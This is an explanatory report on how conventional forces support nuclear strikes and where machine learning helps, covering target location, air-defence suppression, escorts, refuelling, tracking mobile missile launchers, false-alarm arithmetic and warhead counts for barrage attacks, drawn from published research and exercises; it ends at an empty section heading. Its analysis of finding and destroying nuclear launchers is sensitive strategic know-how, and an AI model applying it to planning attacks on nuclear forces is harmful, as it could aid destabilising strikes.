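# Machine learning in the conventional military operations that support nuclear strikes

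## Which conventional tasks a nuclear strike depends on

Conventional support for nuclear operations is the work that non-nuclear forces do to help a nuclear mission succeed. An aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon rarely flies alone. Other crews find its target, refuel it, guard it against enemy fighters, jam or attack the radars along its route, draw defenders elsewhere, and check afterwards what the weapon destroyed. At sea, ships, aircraft and submarines without nuclear weapons protect nuclear-armed submarines and hunt for the other side's. Much of this work consists of detecting objects, sorting them and choosing between plans. Armed forces increasingly build or buy machine learning systems for these tasks, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

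Writing on AI and nuclear weapons mostly deals with early warning and whether a computer should have any part in a decision to launch. The supporting forces get less attention, partly because they look conventional. For example, a program that picks out radar trucks in drone footage for ordinary air warfare could also help clear a path for nuclear-armed aircraft. That would change what a nuclear force can do, which gives an opponent reason to care about the program.

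### Nuclear forces and their purposes

Nuclear weapons reach their targets mainly on land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and aircraft. Ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. Nuclear-armed aircraft include heavy bombers, such as the American B-52, and dual-capable aircraft, which are fighters that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Dual-capable aircraft matter most in NATO. The United States keeps B61 nuclear bombs at air bases in Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Turkey. Breaking Defense's *Sweden sending Gripens to NATO’s Steadfast Noon nuclear drill, in historic first* gives an estimate of about 100 bombs. The bombs stay in American custody in peacetime, but specially certified allied fighters could deliver them in a war.

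A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence between nuclear powers rests largely on each side's belief that the other can do this. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities or economy. The better one side becomes at it, the less the other can count on its second strike. Conventional support can serve either purpose. For example, escorts could help a few surviving bombers reach their targets in a second strike, or support a counterforce attack on missile bases early in a war. An observer watching the aircraft could not tell which mission they were on.

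### An air strike from base to target

Take an imaginary case: one dual-capable fighter, one unpowered bomb, and a target several hundred kilometres inside defended territory.

The mission first needs a political decision. According to Breaking Defense, a NATO mission requires explicit approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, the alliance's forum of defence ministers for nuclear matters, and authorisation from the leaders of the United States and the United Kingdom. The planners also need a target. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and interpretation of sensor data to find, identify and follow targets. The coordinates of an airfield or a bunker may still be accurate after years, but a missile launcher on a truck can drive away before the fighter arrives, so somebody has to keep watching it. Surveillance must also map the defences along the way, because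 missile batteries can move within a week and a route planned around their old positions may pass over their new ones.

On the ground, crews load the weapon. Guards hold the perimeter and air-defence units protect the runway, because an enemy could destroy the fighter before take-off instead of shooting it down later.

A loaded fighter often lacks the range to reach a distant target and return, so a tanker aircraft refuels it in flight. Tankers are large, slow and nearly defenceless, so they orbit beyond the reach of enemy missiles and fighters. The fighter must fly from that orbit to the target and back without refuelling, which limits how deep it can strike. Suppressing the outermost defences protects the fighter and also lets the tankers move forward, which brings more distant targets within range.

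As the fighter carrying the bomb nears defended airspace, an early-warning aircraft with a large radar watches for interceptors and directs the escorts, which are fighters armed with air-to-air missiles. Their job is to keep enemy pilots busy or away, so that the pilot with the bomb does not have to choose between fighting and continuing to the target.

Suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) means jamming, deceiving or destroying radars and missile batteries on the ground so that aircraft can pass. A radar finds an aircraft by the echo of its own radio pulses, and a jammer hides or falsifies that echo. Suppression can be temporary. If a radar crew switches off for ten minutes for fear of an incoming missile, and the strike passes in that time, the suppression has worked. Diversions, such as decoys or a feint from another direction, can also help by drawing interceptors, missiles and commanders'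 attention to the wrong place.

These tasks have to happen in the right order, within minutes. Jamming that starts too early warns the enemy, and escorts that stay too long may be close to a nuclear explosion. The planning and support chapter of the U.S. Air Force's 1998 nuclear doctrine therefore has a section on "Timing and Deconfliction." Deconfliction means keeping friendly forces out of each other's way.

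After the explosion, analysts assess the damage using satellites, reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors. They judge whether the weapon went off where the crew intended and whether the target still functions. If commanders cannot tell, they may send another weapon at a destroyed target or leave a working one alone. Meanwhile, the surviving aircraft need fuel and protection on the way home.

The conventional tasks a strike depends on vary with the weapon. French Rafale fighters carry the ASMP, a nuclear missile with its own engine, which the crew releases some distance from the target. The aircraft still has to get within range, but it can stay out of the innermost defences, and the missile has to cover the last stretch by itself.

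### Why ballistic missiles need less help

A ballistic missile does not need most of the support that an aircraft needs between base and target. It burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target, mostly above the atmosphere, without a tanker or an escort. Air-defence batteries designed against aircraft have little chance of hitting a long-range warhead that arrives at several kilometres a second. Only dedicated missile defences can try to intercept it, and few states have many of these interceptors.

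Nuclear missile strikes still need some conventional support. The missile crew needs accurate target coordinates and a working communications link to the leadership. A missile strike on a mobile target needs fresh surveillance as much as an aircraft strike does, and commanders still want to know the result. Land-based launchers have to survive until launch, which may involve guards, concealment or air defence.

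A declassified 1977 NATO study examined the role of dual-capable aircraft in the alliance's plans for a general nuclear response, and whether missiles could take over some of that role. It also examined how far NATO relied on the same aircraft for conventional operations and limited nuclear use. The study gave no single figure for the number of aircraft required, on the grounds that none would be valid in all circumstances. The number is hard to fix because aircraft waiting on nuclear alert cannot fly conventional missions, and any lost on those missions are no longer available for nuclear alert. Missiles free aircraft for other work, but unlike aircraft they cannot turn back in flight or be switched to conventional bombs.

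Ballistic missile submarines need help mainly with staying hidden, and little with the flight of their missiles. Anti-submarine warfare means finding, following and, in war, attacking submarines. Navies find and follow them chiefly with sonar, which detects them by sound. A navy protects its own ballistic missile submarines by searching the waters around their ports and patrol areas for foreign submarines that might try to follow them out. It threatens an enemy's ballistic missile submarines by trying to follow them.

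The same ships, aircraft and listening devices can do both jobs, which makes a navy's intentions hard to judge. Britain and France each aim to keep at least one ballistic missile submarine at sea at all times. If only one is on patrol, an opponent who can follow it threatens every missile the country has hidden at sea. Losing one escort or tanker would affect an air force far less.

### A worked example

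A simple product shows why support matters so much to an air strike. The numbers are invented. Suppose planners have a 0.9 chance of locating the target correctly, the aircraft has a 0.6 chance of penetrating the defences, and the weapon has a 0.9 chance of striking accurately once the aircraft arrives. If the mission fails whenever any one of these steps fails, the chance of success is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486,

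or slightly less than half. Now let better jamming, escorts and routing raise the chance of penetration to 0.8:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

The chance of success has risen by a third without any change to the bomb, the fighter or the number of nuclear weapons. Perfect intelligence would have raised it less. If the target were located every time but the chance of penetration stayed at 0.6, the chance of success would be only 0.54. The largest possible gains come from improving the step most likely to fail. For aircraft facing modern defences, that step is plausibly penetration, while for a ballistic missile aimed at a truck it is more likely to be locating the target.

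A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is hard to achieve, though. If the aircraft must cross three equally dangerous layers of defence, an overall survival chance of 0.6 means losing about 16 per cent of the aircraft that reach each layer. To raise that chance to 0.8, the supporting forces must more than halve the losses at every layer, to about 7 per cent.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, so that success in one doesn't change the chances of the others. Real missions break this assumption, and the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the product. Suppose conditions favour the attacker on half of all days, with penetration at 0.9 and accuracy at 1.0, and are poor on the other half, with penetration at 0.3 and accuracy at 0.8. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.9. Yet with location at 0.9, the true chance of success is 0.513 instead of 0.486, because good penetration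 and good accuracy tend to come on the same day. The true chance can also be lower than the product, for example when a long detour around the missile batteries improves penetration but gives a mobile target more time to leave.

Dependence matters more once several aircraft attack the same target. If two aircraft each had an independent 0.486 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.74. But both crews will probably use the same coordinates, and if those are wrong, both miss. Treating location as a single shared step lowers the combined chance to about 0.71. Extra aircraft can make up for losses to air defences but not for a mistake in the intelligence, so no number of them can raise the combined chance above 0.9.

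### Where machine learning comes in

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. In training, an algorithm changes those numbers step by step until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Inference is the use of the trained model on new data. Training can take weeks on a large computer, but inference may take only a fraction of a second on a small one, which is why a model can run on an aircraft or a drone.

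Classification is the most common task in this field. The model assigns each input to a category. It may label an object in a patch of a satellite image as a launcher or a lorry, the source of a radar pulse as a search radar or a missile-guidance radar, or the source of an underwater sound as a submarine or a whale. Usually the model produces a score, and an engineer or operator chooses the threshold above which the system raises an alert. Lowering the threshold lets the system detect more real targets but also raises the false alarm rate, the share of harmless objects or signals it wrongly reports as targets. No threshold eliminates both missed targets and false alarms unless the model separates the categories perfectly.

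Reinforcement learning suits problems that involve choosing actions, and it doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. A program tries moves, generally in a simulator, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually favors the moves that led to higher rewards. The reward might be high for a simulated aircraft that reaches its target with fuel to spare and low for one that flies within range of a missile. After many thousands of runs, the program may find routes that a human planner would not have considered, but it may also find routes that work only because the simulator is inaccurate.

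In the worked example, classifiers mostly help with locating the target and with recognising radars and interceptors during penetration. Reinforcement learning and older methods of mathematical planning help with choosing routes, setting timing, and allocating tankers and jammers. Machine learning adds less to striking accurately once the aircraft has arrived, because that depends more on guidance and the crew.

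All of these uses face two difficulties. The first is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, which can degrade its performance. Nuclear missions are an extreme case because nobody has dropped a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Engineers have to train models on data from peacetime recordings, exercises, simulations and conventional wars, and an enemy facing nuclear attack may behave differently from anything in that data. The second difficulty is that the steps of a mission may not fail independently. If one model, or several models with the same training data, helps both to locate the target and to plan the route past its defences, a single error can spoil both steps. Planners who multiply the separate success rates will then misjudge the mission's chance of success.

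### The support in practice

NATO rehearses the air-delivered mission every October in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The 2025 edition ran from 13 to 24 October with about 2,000 personnel. *STEADFAST NOON 25* (2025) lists 70 aircraft from 14 countries, while Dawn's *Nato showcases nuclear drill amid Russian tensions* (2025) reports over 70 aircraft and Breaking Defense reported 71. The 2026 edition, held in Italy, began on 13 October, as NATO (2026) had announced. Forces News' *Unity and resolve* reports that it involved 17 nations on a similar scale to earlier years. *NATO nuclear exercise exacerbates regional tensions*, a commentary by Wang (2026), an officer-college author in China, also puts the number of aircraft at about 70. The number of countries taking part has therefore grown, while the number of aircraft has stayed about the same.

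Most of the newcomers to NATO's nuclear exercise have no nuclear role. They support the nuclear aircraft under a programme called SNOWCAT (Support of Nuclear Operations With Conventional Air Tactics). The Aviationist (2022) divides the aircraft in the exercise into dual-capable fighters and the non-nuclear aircraft that support them under this programme. Kristensen explains in *NATO Nuclear Exercise Underway With Czech and Polish Participation* that the arrangement lets a country assist a nuclear strike without formally being part of it. Polish F-16 fighters flew in the 2010 exercise, and Finland joined in 2024 and Sweden in 2025. Finnish and Swedish jets do not carry nuclear weapons. When Sweden applied for NATO membership, William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, said publicly that the job could include escorting aircraft with simulated nuclear weapons or, in a real war, real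 ones.

The lists of supporting aircraft match most of the stages described above. In 2024 they included fighter escorts, tankers, and planes for reconnaissance and electronic warfare (the military use of radio and radar signals, including jamming). In 2025 NATO sent surveillance, refuelling and command aircraft. Wang's account of 2026 includes early-warning aircraft and tankers, along with drills in alerts, rapid take-offs, loading and perimeter defence. None of the lists includes diversion, and damage assessment appears only if one counts the reconnaissance aircraft. An air force is unlikely to publicise its deceptions, so the absence of diversion is little evidence of whether crews practise it.

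Escort got a good deal of publicity in the autumn of 2026. On 20 and 21 October British Typhoon fighters took part in a French nuclear exercise for the first time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026) describes the exercise, named Rummy: Rafales took off from Saint-Dizier, in eastern France, and simulated a nuclear strike with the Typhoons as escort. No nuclear weapons were on board. Greet (2026), in *British Typhoons Escort French Rafales in First Joint Nuclear Strike Drill*, adds that the sortie was a long-range one and that the Rafales carried air-to-air missiles of their own. (Greet calls the Typhoons' task "defensive counter air", which pilots shorten to DCA, the same letters that NATO uses for dual-capable aircraft.)

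An analyst in Ruitenberg (2026), in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*, called the exercise a revolution for a French force that had always operated alone. That may be fair politically, although two of the force's Rafales had already exercised with German fighters that summer. But the exercise is weak evidence of military capability. At least one Typhoon in the published photographs carried only short-range missiles and fuel tanks, and the full scope of the exercise is not public. The flight showed that British and French crews can fly the mission together, but not how many Rafales would get through a serious defence.

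Four days after the Rummy sortie, on 24 October, British F-35Bs from the aircraft carrier HMS Prince of Wales and Norwegian F-35As escorted an American B-52 over the High North. Forces News' *Lightnings help bring the Thunder* describes it as the first time a B-52 had such an escort. The bomber was taking part in Global Thunder, an annual American exercise that simulates the lead-up to a nuclear war and its conduct. *British and Norwegian F-35s Escort B-52 Taking Part in Exercise Global Thunder* (Greet, 2026) reports that the bomber flew from North Dakota across the Atlantic and back in a single sortie, supported by several tankers. A second B-52 was due to fly at least part of the mission but dropped out with a technical fault. The three-step example above does not account for such failures.

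In November, France and Sweden held their first exercise under "forward deterrence", President Emmanuel Macron's plan for closer nuclear cooperation with European allies (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*). Refuelling was prominent again. From 16 to 18 November, Rafales from France's Strategic Air Forces and a tanker operated with Swedish Gripen fighters in northern Sweden, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur*. The stated aim was interoperability, meaning that the two air forces can use each other's procedures, radios and bases without confusion. France takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning, so conventional help for nuclear aircraft has spread beyond the SNOWCAT arrangement, even where the aircraft and tactics are much the same.

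Military planners use a wider term, conventional-nuclear integration, for planning and operating conventional and nuclear forces together, including in a war where nuclear weapons have been used. SNOWCAT covers only conventional support for a nuclear mission, while integration also covers how an army or air force keeps fighting after a nuclear explosion. Wirtz and Larsen see American interest in integration returning after years in which the Pentagon focused mainly on special operations and counter-terrorism. Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, bases, weapons or communications by conventional and nuclear forces. It can happen without any plan, so it is better kept separate from integration, although Wirtz and Larsen treat the two terms as synonyms.

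How much of this is new is disputed. Cold War armies integrated their nuclear and conventional forces to a degree that now looks reckless. The US Army fielded the Davy Crockett, a short-range nuclear rocket for the battlefield. A commentary in War on the Rocks rejects the comparison and argues that nobody in the US government wants to return to such experiments. Research by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which works for the Pentagon, shows that the Soviet Union and its allies favoured scripted exercises for headquarters staff, with only one side playing. Their logistics exercises often moved real nuclear weapons across the simulated battlefield. The United States held more live atomic manoeuvres, especially in the early years, when its forces were still learning how such weapons could fit into military operations. Each side misread the other's exercises, and that risk remains.

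Until about 2021 NATO did not disclose even the name of its Steadfast Noon exercise, and in 2025, as Dawn reports, it let a small group of journalists on site for the first time. Aircraft types, bases and dates are now public, but public sources on these exercises rarely mention machine learning. The British statement on Rummy and the Swedish one on Excalibur do not mention it. This is only weak evidence that the crews did without it, since air forces seldom describe their software in press releases. Any assessment of machine learning in these missions therefore has to rest on other material, mainly published experiments, procurement and conventional wars in which the same kinds of support have been tried against a real opponent.

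## Surveillance and the tracking of mobile missile launchers

The search is the step most likely to fail in a strike on a mobile missile. The missile travels on a transporter-erector-launcher, a heavy truck that can raise the missile upright and fire it. Russia, China and North Korea keep nuclear missiles on such trucks. In peacetime most of the trucks stay in garrisons or hardened shelters. In a crisis their crews drive some out, and those missiles are then safe only while the enemy does not know where they are.

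FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes sharply increasing investment by the United States, China and Russia in finding mobile missile launchers. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats as an open question whether new US Army and Marine Corps launchers can survive Chinese surveillance. Those launchers carry conventional missiles, but much the same software could search for nuclear-armed launchers.

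### From an image to a location

Optical satellites photograph the ground, and Carnegie Corporation reports that several commercial operators now offer a resolution of 25 centimetres or better, enough to make out people. But these satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that both conditions hold for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. They also checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four had enough light and clear sky at the same time in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

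Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar produces detailed images by combining the echoes that a satellite collects along its path, as if one very long antenna had received them. In another mode, moving-target indication, the radar detects vehicles by the small change in frequency that their motion adds to the echo. This is hard from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than a truck's does, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h. Signals satellites pick up radio transmissions, and several together can locate the transmitter.

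The sensors collect far more data than analysts can look at. A small model on board a satellite can discard scenes of empty countryside before transmission, and larger models on the ground search the rest for possible launchers. In an optical image, a neural network draws a box around each candidate and gives it a score. For radar images, engineers often start with an older statistical method, constant false alarm rate detection, which flags points that are bright compared with their surroundings. A neural network then separates real objects from clutter. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 76 papers on ship detection and related work and found this combination in a number of them.

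A detection may show only that a truck-sized vehicle is on a certain road. Identifying the kind of truck usually takes a sharper image than a wide-area search provides, so software or an analyst uses the detection to cue another sensor, perhaps a drone, to look at that spot before the vehicle leaves. Choosing which sensor to send to which of many candidate vehicles is a scheduling problem, and reinforcement learning is one way to solve it.

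Fusion combines reports from different sensors into one picture. A truck-sized radar echo or a burst of military radio traffic means little alone, but the two mean more together if they come from the same stretch of road within a minute. A learned model can estimate the probability that two reports concern the same object, but the reports have different timings and position errors, and a wrong match adds a nonexistent vehicle to the picture. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, questioned in Inside Science whether anyone could combine so much satellite data reliably and deliver it in time.

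To track a launcher, the software must link sightings over time. Between sightings, it uses the vehicle's speed and a road map to predict where it could have gone. If new images show an empty road, the launcher is probably somewhere else. After a strike, another model can assess the damage by comparing images from before and after, but it can repeat earlier identification errors. If the software mistook a fuel tanker for a launcher, the damage assessment may wrongly list a launcher as destroyed.

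The United States has worked on several of these steps for years. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used algorithms to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American research effort to train algorithms on satellite imagery and other data to recognise preparations for a nuclear missile launch by North Korea or another adversary, and to help track the missiles in a crisis. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green accepted that machine learning could in principle help locate launchers, but cautioned that a disarming strike needs the information in real time.

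### How well the detectors work

Armed forces rarely publish how well their detectors perform. Some of the best public numbers come from a dataset that somebody probably released by accident. In August 2023 researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found Zhousidun, a set of 608 pictures of warships, mostly American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, on a website where developers share training data. The name means "Zeus's shield" and is the Chinese term for Aegis, the American naval air-defence system. Boxes drawn on the pictures mark the ships' radars and missile-launch cells, whereas academic work on ship detection normally marks the whole ship.

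Gupta and colleagues trained a widely used open-source detector, YOLOv8, on these pictures. They measured it by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when a model finds all the right objects and no others. The detector scored 0.926 on the dataset's own 51 test pictures. They then built a three-dimensional computer model of a destroyer at sea and rendered it from many angles. On these images the detector scored 0.45 across all angles and 0.34 from angles like a satellite's. From the satellite-like angles, it found only 18 per cent of the components, although 92 per cent of its detections were correct.

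Part of the drop may come from the artificial look of the rendered images, but that cannot explain why the detector did worse from above than from the side within the same set. The 92 per cent would not carry over to a real search, because every rendered scene contained a destroyer. Most pictures of the ocean contain no destroyer, and each of those is another chance for a false alarm.

The dataset's origin is uncertain. The account name points to ShanghaiTech University, but Gupta and colleagues could not tell whether the author was a naval scientist, an academic or a student hoping to impress employers. They doubted that any military would field a detector this weak, but thought that a small number of real images and modern training methods could make it powerful.

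The U.S. Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental target-recognition program, according to Fetter and Sankaran. The program was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers gave it data on several missiles viewed from nearly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a 90 per cent success rate. The overstated success rate may be worse for a commander than the errors, because nothing in the output gives a reason to doubt it.

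Both tests predate the vision models of 2025 and 2026, which may perform better when the angle changes. However, a better model does not provide pictures of a foreign launcher leaving its shelter in wartime. Gupta and colleagues argue that because everyone can download the same algorithms, militaries' detectors increasingly differ because of their data. Governments are spending large sums on training data. In 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the armed forces and intelligence services, announced a contract worth up to about $700 million for data labelling, which means marking objects in images so that models can learn to recognise them.

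### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 1,000,000 vehicles. A detector flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 95 launchers and about 10,000 other vehicles, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged vehicles is a launcher.

If a second sensor checks every report, with the same error rates and with errors unrelated to the detector's, about 90 of the true reports and 100 of the false ones remain, so nearly half of the remaining reports are right. Before any sensor reports, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 9,999. Each independent positive report multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. One report raises them to about 1 to 105, two to about 0.9 to 1, and three to about 86 to 1.

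In practice, errors are seldom independent. A long crane with many axles resembles a launcher in both photographs and radar images. Models trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, and a false entry in a shared map misleads every program that uses it. Suppose the country has 1,000 heavy cranes and tank transporters that the detector always flags and the checking sensor flags half the time. Each can still have an overall false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but both will flag about 500 of these vehicles, along with about 86 others.

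| Checks | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Detector and independent check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Detector and check that confuse the same vehicles | 90 | 586 | 13% |

More pictures do not necessarily help, since running ten photographs of the same crane through the same model gives little more evidence than running one. Different sensors can also miss a launcher for the same reason. For example, neither a camera nor a radar can detect a truck under a concrete roof.

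Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even a far better detector, with a false alarm rate of only 0.01 per cent, could produce about 100 false targets for every true one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, a hundred times as many as in the example above, where the same detector would produce roughly one false report per launcher. The amount of ordinary traffic in the search area therefore matters as much as the quality of the model. This makes peacetime intelligence on garrisons and patrol routes valuable, since analysts who know where launchers usually drive can ignore most of the country's lorries.

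False alarms waste an attacker's weapons and time, but missing a launcher is worse because it can fire back. In the example, two checks leave ten launchers unreported, so the attacker has a reason to set a low threshold and accept more false reports.

### Twenty-four minutes between satellites

A correct report of a launcher's position soon goes out of date. If a launcher is moving at 40 km/h and the next radar satellite arrives 24 minutes later, the launcher can have covered 40 × 24/60 = 16 km. It could be anywhere in a circle of π × 16² ≈ 800 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search considerably. On a single road without junctions, the launcher must be somewhere along a 32 km stretch. If the satellite misses the launcher and another arrives 24 minutes later, the radius of the circle doubles and its area grows fourfold, to about 3,200 square kilometres.

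The figure of 24 minutes comes from *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), which examines a hypothetical American-led operation against a small force of North Korean mobile missiles. Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated which parts a satellite could observe from different positions, given the mountains. Satellites passing within 1,500 km of the peninsula could observe 90 per cent of the roads on average, and a typical radar satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. The estimate counts 20 American and allied military and intelligence satellites and assumes that their owners would share the data in wartime. These rounded inputs give 50 passes a day, or an average of one every 29 minutes, while the article's best case is "as few as 24 minutes". Some gaps would be longer than the average, because satellites that several governments launched separately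 do not arrive at even intervals.

Lieber and Press also added drones to the satellites in their analysis. Four drones circling 80 km outside North Korea could watch 54 per cent of its roads continuously. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each with five minutes to reach a suspicious vehicle, could identify targets along 84 per cent. Together the two groups would cover 97 per cent. These percentages measure how much of the road network the sensors could observe if the drones survived. They do not account for whether software would pick the right truck out of the traffic. Lieber and Press wrote that radar satellites do not solve the problem of finding mobile targets and that concealment remains possible, but they argued that a country can no longer take concealment for granted.

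### Hiding in the gaps

Critics reply that satellite orbits are predictable, so a launcher crew can hide while a satellite is overhead and drive to the next shelter after it passes. The Stanton Foundation's unsigned *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* estimates that a crew can move tens of kilometres in each gap of tens of minutes without risk of detection. After several such moves, the attacker has lost track of the launcher and will not find it again as long as it can keep hiding.

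Lieber and Press had anticipated this tactic, arguing that it requires precise information on orbits and leaves little margin for error. The point about orbits is weak, since amateur astronomers publish the paths of many secret satellites. The margin for error is a more serious problem for the crew, because a breakdown or a blocked road could leave the launcher in the open when the next satellite arrives. But the attacker also has little margin for error, because to disarm a country it must locate all the launchers at nearly the same time. If it has an independent 95 per cent chance of locating each of 20 launchers, it has only a 36 per cent chance of locating all 20.

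*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated satellite constellations and launchers together. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more radar satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The thesis also found that cheap or readily available countermeasures could defeat the system. The Stanton Foundation proposal makes the same case, naming jammers and decoys, but it is so similar to the thesis that the two hardly count as independent evidence. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) had already questioned whether an American radar constellation then under discussion could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently. Li still did not consider the missiles safe, because the American nuclear arsenal was large enough to threaten them anyway.

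Cost alone no longer rules out trying to track launchers with radar satellites. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses budgets for the US legislature, studied a constellation of 21 large ones. It estimated, according to Fetter and Sankaran, that they would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. The system could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Today the Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. They search about a hundred times more slowly than the large ones, so by that crude measure 2,100 of them would match the 21, for $10–21 billion before launch costs. But small antennas are worse at detecting slow vehicles, and nobody has shown that such a fleet could track launchers.

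India approved a plan for 52 surveillance satellites in October 2024, 31 of them to come from private companies. Pakistan, its nuclear-armed neighbour, relies heavily on mobile launchers. The planned total is close to MacDonald's minimum, but that minimum is for radar satellites designed specifically to track mobile launchers, so the number alone does not show that India could track Pakistan's missiles. More frequent satellite passes would still make it harder for Pakistani crews to move unobserved.

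Machine learning models can shorten the delay between a satellite's pass and a usable report, and they may recognise a launcher when it reappears after a gap in observation, but they cannot get data from inside a tunnel. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduces a set of articles on whether the United States could destroy enough of an opponent's nuclear forces to limit the damage of retaliation, and describes US prospects as "poor and declining". Sceptics doubt that a large, well-run force can be tracked continuously, and they have the stronger case. A small force with few roads and shelters is less secure.

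### Evidence from war

In the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Israel had more success finding Iranian launchers during Operation Rising Lion, its June 2025 campaign against Iran. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles and the next waves only tens. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's pre-war force.

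That count comes from a belligerent and is subject to the usual difficulties of damage assessment. Even if it is accurate, two-thirds of the launchers survived, which would be disastrous for an attacker facing a nuclear force. Iran's crews also had to fire repeatedly, giving away a position with each launch, whereas a nuclear launcher could stay hidden until its only shot. CSIS attributes the success to years of intelligence preparation, infiltration of Iran's military and precision weapons, including drones that Israel had smuggled into the country. It does not mention machine learning, so the campaign provides little evidence of what learned models add.

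CSIS also used a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020 to estimate how many of China's mobile intercontinental missiles would survive an American nuclear attack. Very few would survive a peacetime attack. In the 2030s, with the force on high alert and American surveillance still improving, at most 22 launchers would remain, with fewer than 30 working warheads. In the model, the launchers disperse from garrisons to underground forward sites, which gives American sensors several chances to detect them. The garrisons are fixed, so an attacker who has mapped them and learned the routes between the sites may never need to follow a launcher across open country. If so, machine learning may contribute more by sorting peacetime images over many years than by tracking launchers during a crisis.

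### From a nuclear barrage to a conventional missile

An attacker who knows only roughly where a launcher is can try to destroy every place it could have reached, which strategists call a barrage. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the launcher can keep driving during that time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a barrage would take several to a dozen nuclear warheads for each launcher that must stay on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose among roads or drive across country.

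Rough arithmetic with invented numbers gives similar results. If warheads arrive 30 minutes after the last sighting of a launcher that moves at 40 km/h, the launcher may be anywhere within 20 km, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each explosion wrecks any truck within 3 km, it covers about 28 square kilometres. The attacker therefore needs at least 45 warheads, and more in practice because circles cannot fill an area without overlapping. If the launcher is confined to a single road, it is somewhere along a 40 km stretch, each explosion covers 6 km of it, and seven warheads are enough. For 100 launchers, the attacker needs 700 warheads if each is confined to a single road and at least 4,500 if they can move in any direction, which is more than any country now deploys.

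Better tracking sharply reduces the number of warheads an attacker needs. A launcher moving at 40 km/h takes 4.5 minutes to travel 3 km, so a nuclear warhead with a destructive radius of 3 km can still destroy it using a location that old. An attacker who could correct the warhead's aim within 4.5 minutes of impact would need one weapon instead of 45. A single conventional warhead that wrecks a truck within 50 metres could also be enough, but the location could be no more than 4.5 seconds old.

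A conventional missile can hit a mobile launcher if the launcher has stopped, if a sensor tracks the launcher and sends the missile corrections, or if the missile carries a seeker that finds the launcher during the final approach. Fetter and Sankaran explain that American nuclear missiles receive no new information after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the link or divert the warhead. Some conventional missiles, such as newer versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile, can be given new targets in flight. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of Lieber and Press's article, says that greater accuracy already allows attackers in some cases to use conventional weapons against nuclear forces.

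An attacker that used conventional missiles instead of a nuclear barrage would not have to use nuclear weapons first and would avoid most of the fallout, which could make a disarming strike more tempting. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that conventional counterforce and missile defence together reduce the margin of survivability on which deterrence has long depended. The argument holds only where conventional weapons can arrive in time. Cruise missiles from aircraft or submarines would need hours to reach strategic targets deep inside Russia or China, and a launcher can move many times before they arrive.

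An aircraft or drone circling over a launcher's operating area can strike within minutes of a detection, before the launcher moves away. CSIS points out that circling there requires control of the air, which the United States could not count on in a war with China, and that such a war might use up its stocks of long-range conventional missiles. A conventional hunt for launchers would therefore depend on first suppressing the air defences that protect them.

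## Suppressing enemy air defences

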